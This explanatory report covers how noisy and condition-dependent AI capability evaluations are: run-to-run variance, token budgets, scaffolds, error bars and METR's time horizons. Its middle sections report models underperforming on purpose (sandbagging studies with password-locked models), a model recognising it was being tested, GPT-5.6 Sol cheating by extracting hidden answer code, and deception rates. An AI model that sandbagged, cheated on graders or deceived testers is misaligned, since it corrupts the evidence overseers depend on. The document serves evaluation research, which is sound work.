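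A 50% time horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of completing each task of that length. Six successes in six attempts also don't prove that a model can do a task reliably, since a model with a 90% success rate would pass all six about half the time.

In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.1, a mid-range open model, on 16 coding scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user, and ran every combination five times. Of the 32 combinations, 15 passed the formal checks every time, one failed every time and 16 varied. They describe the variation as concentrated in a small set of cases, although it affected half of the combinations. The overall quality score barely changed, averaging 67.3 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.9.

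More recent frontier models are inconsistent too. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined five runs by each of five leading agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Depending on the agent, between 27% and 42% of the tasks changed result from run to run. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks on its first run but failed 21 of them at least once in the other four. On another benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time.

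The share of unstable tasks is uncertain. Sediqin and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.6 in two rounds with the same configuration, running each task five times per round. In the first round, results varied between runs on 25% of 87 tasks. In the second, which used 50 of those tasks, results varied on 46%, while the researchers would have expected about 26%.

An agent may submit an answer on one attempt and none on the next. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents four scientific tasks, such as predicting the structure of RNA molecules. They tried 432 configurations on each task, varying the model, time limit and instructions, and ran each one five times. In 42% of cases, the agent submitted an answer in some runs but not others. The share was 18% for astronomy questions and 72% for RNA structures. The time limits were only 5 to 20 minutes, so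 many runs may have failed only because they ran out of time.

### One task, hundreds of attempts

Pass-or-fail results hide how good or bad each attempt was. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) avoided this by using a task with a continuous score. Coding agents had to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights the agents never saw. The starting program scored 0.7148. The study included 584 runs, and its main experiment tested six agent-model pairings 52 times each.

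Among attempts that followed the rules, the median score was 0.741, and the middle 90% of scores ranged from 0.722 to 0.759. Scores within a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which was larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two agents on the same model using three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible draws.

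These scores also show how a pass mark can turn small differences in quality into mixed results. More than 95% of the rule-following attempts would have passed with a mark of 0.72, but fewer than 5% with a mark of 0.76. With a mark of 0.741, about half would have passed, and the agents would have looked very inconsistent although their programs differed only slightly. Some mixed results in other studies may have the same cause, but not all do, since the broken Django repair was useless rather than slightly worse.

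Keeping the best of several attempts helped mainly by avoiding bad ones. Compared with a single attempt, keeping the best of ten raised the 5th percentile score by 0.024 and the 95th percentile score by only 0.008. The median score for the best of ten was 0.755.

Taking the highest score also favours cheating. Ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment broke the rules on data, for example by training on flights reserved for evaluation, and these ten included the seven highest scores. An evaluator who reports the best of many attempts has to check how the agent achieved it. Some of the improvement in the runs that followed the rules was also specific to the year of the test data. On flights from the following year, the programs from those runs kept only a third of their gain over the starting program.

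### How reliable is a single run?

Researchers often summarise this kind of variation with the intraclass correlation (ICC). For one model tested several times on a set of tasks, it is

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² is the variance between attempts at the same task. It is 1 for the all-or-nothing model described earlier and 0 for the coin-flip model. For Sonnet 4.6 on the 87 tasks, Sediqin and colleagues found an ICC of 0.78, so about a fifth of the variance in its scores came from which attempt they happened to look at.

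Mustahsan and colleagues measured the ICC with 64 attempts per question on GAIA, a test of research questions that need several steps and tools. On the hardest level, GPT-4o answered 6.6% correctly with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly with an ICC of 0.63. These figures show that GPT-5 was more capable, but they don't support the researchers' conclusion that it was also more consistent. The variance between attempts at the same question works out to about 0.094 for GPT-5 and 0.044 for GPT-4o, so GPT-5's results varied about twice as much. GPT-4o's varied less mainly because it nearly always failed. GPT-5 had the higher ICC because the variance between questions had grown even more than the variance between attempts.

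A high ICC alone therefore does not show that a model is dependable, and comparing two models' ICCs can mislead readers unless they also see the variance between attempts.

The ICC can also compare configurations instead of tasks. Wiedmann and colleagues found that differences between configurations explained 46% of the variance in scores among runs that made a genuine attempt at the task. The other 54% came from repeating the same configuration. If r is the ICC of one run, the reliability of an average over k runs is

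k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When r is 0.46, this rises to 0.81 for five runs and 0.90 for ten. *Business Arena* (2026), which has models run businesses in a simulated marketplace, reports 0.89 for five runs and 0.94 for ten.

### How many attempts are enough?

The number depends on the question. To detect a difference Δ between two agents when repeated runs have a standard deviation of σ, an evaluator needs roughly

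n = 16 × (σ/Δ)²

runs of each agent. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

| Question | Repeats needed | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Do two coding agents differ by 5 points over 500 tasks? | 2 runs of each | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| Do they differ by 2 points? | 9 runs of each | Bjarnason and colleagues |
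| Do they differ by 1 point? | 36 runs of each | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| Which configuration of an agent works better on a scientific task? | about 5 runs of each | Wiedmann and colleagues |
| Does a larger model do better on the flight task? | about 21 runs of each | Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka |
| Which of two agents does better on the flight task? | about 39 to 113 runs of each | Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka |
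| What is a model's ICC on GAIA? | 8 to 16 attempts per question, or 32 on the hardest level | Mustahsan and colleagues |

The first three rows need few runs because each run averages over 500 tasks, but their figures apply only to those 500 tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues show that when the goal is to draw conclusions about similar tasks, spending a fixed budget on new tasks usually improves the estimate more than spending it on repeats. With n tasks and T attempts at each, the variance of the average score is σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT), and extra attempts reduce only the second term. When METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, it attributed the changes mainly to its new set of tasks and to random noise during the runs.

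This averaging isn't possible for a single dangerous task, and ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often a model succeeds at it. In AISI's tests, the model succeeded in six of ten attempts at one attack and three of ten at the other, which is weak evidence that the second was harder for it. If the true rates were 60% and 30%, an evaluator would need about 40 attempts at each attack to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Measuring success rates far below these requires other methods.

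## How much do test conditions change the result?

Repeating a test shows how much a model's results vary under one set of conditions, but not how the model would do with another prompt, better tools or a larger budget. Changing these conditions can affect the score far more than chance does. For example, moving Devstral-2 from one scaffold to another cut its SWE-Bench-Verified score from 63.5% to 34.9%, a far larger difference than any between repeated runs. A score therefore describes how a model performs under particular test conditions.

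### Prompts, settings, scaffolds and safeguards

A prompt can change a result by giving the model part of the answer. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gpt-5-thinking-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, attempted a set of simulated network attacks. Without hints, it solved one scenario twice and never solved the others. With hints, it solved that scenario consistently and three more at least once. Prompts without hints have less predictable effects. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, on several models. Some irrelevant prompts raised scores, and different models responded to different ones.

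The full GPT-5 model did worse on the network attacks than the smaller version. OpenAI thinks this is probably because the full model typically stopped sooner. An evaluator who tested only the full model, reasonably assuming it was stronger, would have underestimated what an attacker could do with GPT-5.

Better scaffolds once made a large difference to coding agents. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the best available agent on SWE-bench with the best model in a simple scaffold. In late 2024, the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the benchmark has become too easy to show it. More elaborate scaffolds don't always help. Devstral-2, for example, scored lower with the more elaborate of its two scaffolds.

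Safeguards can make a model refuse a task it could do. Tests with safeguards on measure what an ordinary user can get, while tests with them off measure what someone who defeats them can get. Both matter, because AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. The expert effort needed for some requests, however, differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Safety training can also change behaviour a great deal. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5 took deceptive actions in about 4% of attempts at tests designed to provoke them, while a "helpful-only" version did so in 28%. These rates measure the tendency to deceive, so they don't show how much ability the safety training concealed.

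### The AISI and Irregular budget study

An agent's token budget limits how much text it can read and write during an attempt. Evaluators used to assume that a larger budget would change little, because older agents lost track of their work or got stuck long before they ran out of tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, found that this assumption no longer held.

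AISI and Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its own private collection of hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, in each of which the model acts and sees the result. The newer models could make use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluations usually allowed. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, both teams also used software that condensed the earlier history of an attempt.

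Success rates rose with the budget for older and newer models, and rose more for the newer ones. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points:

success(B) = s₀ + d × log₂(B/B₀)

where s₀ is the success rate at a starting budget B₀, and d is the gain per doubling. To illustrate what is at stake, AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Under the formula, this model gains 5.4 points per doubling, so it would score 17.5% with 10 million tokens and about 35% with 100 million. The formula must fail eventually, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

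The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded these tasks as beyond the models' ability.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that all ten models in AISI's results on 71 hacking tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Their test for improvement was lenient, requiring a gain of only one point per tenfold increase in tokens. But *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also reports gains of up to 59% on longer attacks between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no plateau.

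The March study shows the direction of the effect more clearly than its size. AISI warns that it made too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely and could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which many attackers could afford.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high for small budgets because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again as extra tokens go to attempts that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical, but it doesn't show the limit of what the model can do. An attacker who badly wants a particular success may spend well beyond it.

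### Why newer models can lose more

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up from July 2026, compares the time human experts need for 289 software and hacking tasks with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve each one. The number of tokens grows roughly as the human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes experts 60 times as long needs about 18 to 60 times as many tokens. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

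A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This makes little difference for an older model, which would have failed those tasks anyway, but a newer model may lose tasks it could have finished. At the frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon for 80% success on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is very rough because the longest task in the collection in May took only 12 hours.

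The token budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. For models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* nevertheless uses the 2.5-million-token limit on purpose. The limit keeps results comparable over time, and without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their time horizons. This is reasonable for tracking a trend, as long as nobody treats the result as the most a model can do.

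Larger budgets do not help equally everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models far more tokens than usual on five other tests, with these average gains:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
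| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Scores on the two software tests rose little partly because the tests' usual budgets were already large. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on them between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores, by contrast, levelled off within a small budget. AISI suggests that more tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

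The effect of extra spending varies even within cybersecurity. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, rose with spending, but that extra spending brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, where an agent investigates an attack. On BOTS v1, the extra money often went to more searches after the agent had already missed the key evidence.

Scores also depend on how many times a model may answer. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and gave credit if any was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when they were not. As with pass@k, users can get the full benefit of either gain only if they can recognise a right answer.

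### An error in one direction

Under-elicitation means that a test brings out less than a model's full ability, so it can only lower the score. Running more attempts does not correct it. GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% with the old scaffold and 71% with a better one. More attempts with the old scaffold would only have made the 5% estimate more precise.

Trying other set-ups can close the gap between a model's measured and actual ability, but it introduces a smaller error that inflates the score. If an evaluator tries twenty prompts and reports the highest score, that score is probably partly luck. Retesting the best prompt on new tasks corrects for this. The evaluator still can't know how much better an untried set-up would do, which is one reason to leave a safety margin.

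### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can measure how well elicitation works by hiding an ability in a model themselves. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. The share recovered is

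recovery = (E − L) / (U − L)

where L is the score without the password, U the score with it, and E the score after elicitation. If a model scores 25% when locked, 85% when unlocked and 82% after elicitation, the recovery is 95%.

On programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered less, however many there were. Reinforcement learning could often recover most of the rest if the researchers could recognise good answers and the weak demonstrations were good enough to start from. This is worrying for abilities that human experts lack, because nobody could supply good demonstrations of them.

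*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared several methods on models with hidden abilities. According to Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, it found that fine-tuning worked but steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to a model's internal activity, did not. Le and colleagues tried a different adjustment. They recorded the model's activity when it answered honestly and when it underperformed, and took the difference between the averages as a direction v. At a few chosen layers, they then replaced the activity h with

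h − (h · v)v + t*v

where v has length 1 and t* is the honest model's average position along it. This sets the position to the honest value instead of nudging it. In one model they examined closely, accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 61% of the way to the honest value and then rose sharply, which would explain why a nudge often fails.

The method recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden ability in eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning. Results on other models were more mixed. The method recovered only 44% on one of Hofstätter and colleagues' own models, and it failed on models whose developers had used circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts harmful answers inside the model. Le and colleagues also made the honest recordings for the password-locked models by running each model with its password, which an evaluator might not have.

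Taylor and colleagues tested whether evaluators could tell which models were underperforming on purpose. A red team prepared five models, two of which did so, and a blue team had to find them. In the first round, the blue team classified only one of the five correctly. In the second, when it could also train the models, it classified two correctly. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration brought out the full ability of both underperforming models, but the blue team ran out of time before trying it on the tasks where one of them was underperforming.

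That training also raised some honest models' scores by about 10 points, so a rise did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. In a later analysis, the training raised the score of one underperforming model, Oak, by about 35 points on a hacking test where the password added only 13. By the formula above, recovery was about 270%, so the training must have done more than uncover what the red team hid. The blue team also kept whichever stage of training scored best on the test, which may have exaggerated some of the gains.

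These experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning can undo underperformance that researchers built into a model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes this kind of underperformance from the kind that arises from a model's own learned objectives, which Taylor and colleagues warn may be harder to undo.

### Deliberate underperformance and METR's check on GPT-5

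A model that underperforms on purpose could make even a well-designed evaluation underestimate its capabilities. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes deliberate underperformance possible. By late 2025, AISI had found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but had no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously.

METR looked for signs of deliberate underperformance when it assessed GPT-5 over three weeks in 2025. OpenAI gave METR access to some of the model's written reasoning. METR had another model, o4-mini, review 789 runs, and found no clear evidence. But staff who read some of the reasoning found GPT-5 discussing that it was being tested, and sometimes changing its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run it correctly named METR and the task, but in others it guessed wrong.

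Reading the model's reasoning helps only if the model hasn't learned to leave out incriminating thoughts. METR therefore also gave OpenAI an assurance checklist of questions about facts that outsiders can't observe. OpenAI replied that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no elicitation method that would drastically improve the results. For at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed, METR was also confident that the failures reflected real limits.

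METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. The evidence was reasonable for that model, since METR also thought the model was far from able to fake the results undetected. But METR relied on the developer's word for part of the evidence, and it expected to need much more rigorous methods as models approached dangerous levels of ability.

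### When scores are too high

The review of GPT-5's reasoning also caught many cases of cheating, which pushes scores in the other direction. METR (2026) found so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not settle on a time horizon. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
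|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It instead concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR also suspects that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat.

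Contamination raises scores when a model was trained on a test's questions or answers. If it has memorised a share m of the tasks and would solve the rest at a rate p, its score is m + (1 − m)p. With p at 40% and a tenth of the tasks memorised, the score would be 46%. McFadyen and colleagues used only twelve FrontierMath problems, all public, and warn that newer models may have trained on them. One memorised problem could add more than 8 points, and the increase would look like progress between model generations.

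Lenient grading can have the same effect. When METR gave an AI agent real software tasks, its code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review. The pass rate on those tests alone would have greatly overstated how much of the code a project could use.

Errors that raise a score don't reliably cancel those that lower it.

### What a report must state

Many published scores lack the information readers need to judge these errors. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources of scores for the tests they used, including developers' own reports and public leaderboards. Of these sources, 69% did not give a token limit and 56% did not give the number of independent attempts per task.

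AISI gives a good example of a fuller statement. It estimates that, in its own set-up and with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in its collection. For a reader to interpret a score used to judge risk, the report should state:

- the exact version of the model, since a later version of Claude Mythos Preview did better than the one AISI first tested, along with its settings and whether its safeguards were on;
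- the prompts, hints, scaffold and tools, and any further training for the test;
- the limits on tokens, time and cost, and whether the score was still rising when the model reached them;
- the number of attempts at each task, the number of answers allowed per attempt, any feedback on them, and which answer counted;
- how the grader worked, how the evaluator checked for contamination, and what the score would be if cheating counted differently;
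- what the evaluator did to look for deliberate underperformance, and which conclusions depend on the developer's assurances.

Evaluators should also report how many failures happened because the budget ran out. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs with feedback, this caused 39% of failures on TerminalBench but only about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. A larger budget might have turned some of the TerminalBench failures into successes, whereas nearly all failed attempts on SWE-Bench Pro ended with the model repeating the same answer.

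## How can a performance distribution be estimated from a limited set of tasks?

Even when test conditions are fully described, a score comes from a limited set of tasks, so an evaluator has to generalise from those tasks to judge how a model would do on similar ones. The simplest statistical methods put an error bar on the average score. More complex methods fit a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get harder. METR's time horizon comes from such a curve, and outside researchers have examined it closely and found weaknesses in it.

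### Error bars and related questions

The usual starting point is *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), in which Evan Miller of Anthropic treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error is the typical distance between the average on such a sample and the average on the larger set. It is

SE = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of questions. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. If a model answers 60% of 200 questions correctly, its standard error is 3.5 points and the interval runs from 53% to 67%.

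This formula assumes that the questions are unrelated, but many tests ask several questions about the same passage or the same piece of software. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of its questions wrong. If the questions come in groups of m, and scores within a group have a correlation of ρ, the standard error becomes

clustered SE = SE × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the 200 questions are in 20 groups of ten, and scores on questions in the same group have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error rises to 8.1 points and the interval widens to about 44% to 76%. A test with only 36 unrelated questions would give the same interval. Miller found that on some popular tests the clustered standard error was more than three times the simple one.

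Evaluators can compare two models more precisely than they can measure either one, provided both models answer the same questions. Both tend to find the same questions hard, and subtracting their scores question by question cancels much of that shared variation:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Thomas Kwa, who helped to develop the time horizon metric at METR, writes that its error bars are somewhat smaller for comparisons between models. He still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

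The standard error formula fails on small tests with extreme results. If a model solves ten tasks out of ten, the sample standard deviation s is zero, so the standard error is also zero, which would mean the model was certain to solve an eleventh task.

### Redrawing families, tasks and attempts

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by reusing the data. A computer draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the result, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of results as the interval.

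When tasks are related, the computer has to redraw them in groups. In early 2026, METR's suite had 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, and each model attempted each task several times. METR therefore uses a hierarchical bootstrap:

1. Draw families at random, allowing repeats.
2. Draw tasks within each of those families.
3. Draw attempts within each of those tasks.
4. Calculate the model's time horizon from the result, and start again.

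Redrawing only the attempts would make the result look too precise. The all-or-nothing model described earlier always solves half its tasks and never solves the rest, so every redraw would give 50% and the interval would have zero width.

Kwa takes the resulting intervals literally. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa says he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

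A bootstrap can't draw tasks that the evaluator never had. If the longest task in a suite takes 30 hours, no redraw will contain one that takes 100. The interval also leaves out any source of error that the bootstrap doesn't redraw, such as a badly chosen curve or wrong estimates of how long the tasks take people.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

In item response theory, described earlier, the chance of success depends on the gap between a model's ability θ and a task's difficulty b. The evaluator knows neither at the start, so software finds the abilities and difficulties that make the observed passes and failures most probable. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. The fitted curve then predicts the model's success rate at any difficulty, including on tasks that only other models have attempted.

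The same mathematics identifies which tasks are worth running. If p is the model's chance of success on a task and a is the slope of the curve, the uncertainty in its ability is roughly

SE of θ = 1 / √(Σ a² p(1 − p))

where the sum runs over the tasks. The quantity p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a task with even odds and about 0.01 for one that the model solves 99% of the time. One task near the limit of a model's ability is therefore worth about 25 easy ones.

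The method assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model. This is a reasonable approximation when skills improve together, but it fails for a model with an unusual strength. METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 include such a case.

### What partial pooling does to extreme results

Evaluators often have results from only a few attempts at each task. If a model solves a task five times out of five, the obvious estimate of its success rate is 100%, which may well be too high. Averaging all the tasks would avoid such extreme estimates but hide the differences between tasks.

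A hierarchical Bayesian model assumes that the success rates of similar tasks come from a common distribution. It estimates that distribution from all the tasks and uses it to adjust the estimate for each one. Statisticians call this partial pooling because it is a compromise between estimating each task separately and treating them all as one. In 2025, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at AISI released HiBayES, a framework for such models designed particularly for evaluations with fewer than about 20 data points. It can represent several levels at once, such as attempts within tasks and tasks within subjects.

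A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose that the common distribution has an average of μ and counts for as much as w extra attempts. If a model succeeds c times in m attempts, the estimate for that task is

(c + wμ) / (m + w)

With an average success rate of 60%, this gives:

| Result on one task | Separate estimate | Strong pooling (w = 4) | Weak pooling (w = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 successes in 5 attempts | 100% | 82% | 96% |
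| 3 successes in 5 attempts | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0 successes in 5 attempts | 0% | 27% | 5% |

The data largely determine w, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose it. If most tasks have mixed results, a run of five successes is probably partly luck, so w is large and the estimate moves strongly towards the average. If the AI model solves nearly every task either always or never, the common distribution is bimodal and w is small, so the estimates for those tasks stay close to the observed 0% or 100%. In both cases the estimates never reach 0% or 100%, and each has an interval that narrows with more attempts.

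Pooling can also obscure a dangerous result. Suppose a model's average success rate on a group of biology tasks is 10%, but it solves one hazardous task in all five attempts. With w = 4, the pooled estimate for that task is 60%. This may be the best single guess under the assumptions, but the five successes already show that the model can do the task, so a report should give the raw count as well. Evaluators also need a reason to believe that the tasks they pool are similar.

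### METR's curve

METR's time horizon is an application of item response theory in which human working time stands in for difficulty. METR models a given AI model's chance of success on a task as

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the AI model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β separately for each model and gives each task a weight of 1/√(family size), so a family of sixteen similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

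To find t, METR usually has several professionals attempt a task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks had no usable human time, so METR used expert estimates for those.

The time horizon for any other success rate follows from the same curve:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

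At 80% this is h(1/4)^(1/β). For h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, roughly METR's values for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. A steeper curve with the same 50% horizon describes a much more dependable model:

| Success rate | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 121 hours | 48 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.2 hours | 3 hours |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 80 minutes |
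| 99% | 20 seconds | 7 minutes |

Only part of this table could be based on evidence. No task in the suite took more than 30 hours, so both figures for a 20% success rate are extrapolations. Kwa says in his note for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

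A time horizon measures the human labour a model can replace, and the model usually works much faster than a person. It also applies only to tasks like those in the suite, which are mostly software and research. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the method to mathematical programming puzzles and similarly treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark rather than constants of the model.

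### Twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6

METR's estimate of a roughly 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's chart of time horizons helped create an impression that AI progress was accelerating. The newsletter quotes a warning from METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

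About 15% of the tasks in the suite are public. When METR removed them, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' estimates changed by no more than 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the drop came from five AI research tasks from a benchmark called RE-Bench. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of these tasks, from 25% to 100% on another, and from 25% to 86% on a third.

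METR thinks that Opus 4.6's scores on the public tasks are real, and that the large drop without those tasks illustrates how much a few tasks can matter. It thinks so because Anthropic said that the model had not trained on them, METR's own simple checks found no sign of memorised answers, and the model also does well on optimisation work in other tests. RE-Bench tasks involve this kind of work, such as making a program faster. Neither estimate is wrong, since they differ in how much optimisation work they include and nobody has defined how much a representative set of tasks should contain.

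METR's note from March 2026, by Alexander Barry, lists the main sources of uncertainty for recent models:

| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks, with only about 230 to cover lengths from one second to over 20 hours | Often a factor of 2 either way, which the published intervals include | Also included in the intervals |
| Shape of the curve | Reasonable alternatives lower it by up to 35% | Reasonable alternatives raise it by up to 100% |
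| Public tasks | Little change without them, except a 40% fall for Opus 4.6 | Lower without them for most recent models |
| Errors in the human times | Correcting them might lower it by about 30%, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible | Correcting them might raise it by about 20%, but anything from 0% to 50% is possible |
| More complex statistical models | Unclear, but probably within the published intervals | Unclear |

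The shape of the curve matters because the fit heavily penalizes failures on easy tasks. Each failure adds a penalty of −ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of success. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 50% and 6.9 when p is 99.9%. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, so the best fit is a shallower curve, which predicts a higher chance of such failures. With few long tasks to constrain the other end, the shallower curve then reaches 50% at a longer task length.

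Barry tested this by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the results, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. An earlier mistake in METR's software had flattened the curves further, and correcting it in March lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Errors in the human times also tend to raise the highest estimates. Barry found that about 80% of estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks listed as longest are therefore likely to include many whose times were overestimated. If a 6-hour task is listed at 18 hours, a model that solves it gets credit for a task three times as long.

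To estimate this effect, Barry added extra random error to the human times, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes without the public tasks. The method is very uncertain, because adding the same amount of error sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. Even so, most of the corrections METR tried gave estimates below 12 hours, and nearly all the results are within the published interval.

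### Why the upper bound stays open

The interval for Opus 4.6 is lopsided. The estimate is 2.3 times the lower end, and the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate. Opus 4.6 succeeded on many shorter tasks, which rules out a low horizon. Ruling out a high one requires failures on long tasks, and the suite had few long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed.

This is the statistical effect of saturation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, point out that a very good model and an extremely good one both score 100% on a test that is too easy for them, so the test can't tell them apart. The uncertainty grows well before that point. Suppose that a model attempts 20 unrelated tasks of the same length once each, and that β is known to be 0.6. The formula for the standard error of an ability gives these approximate intervals:

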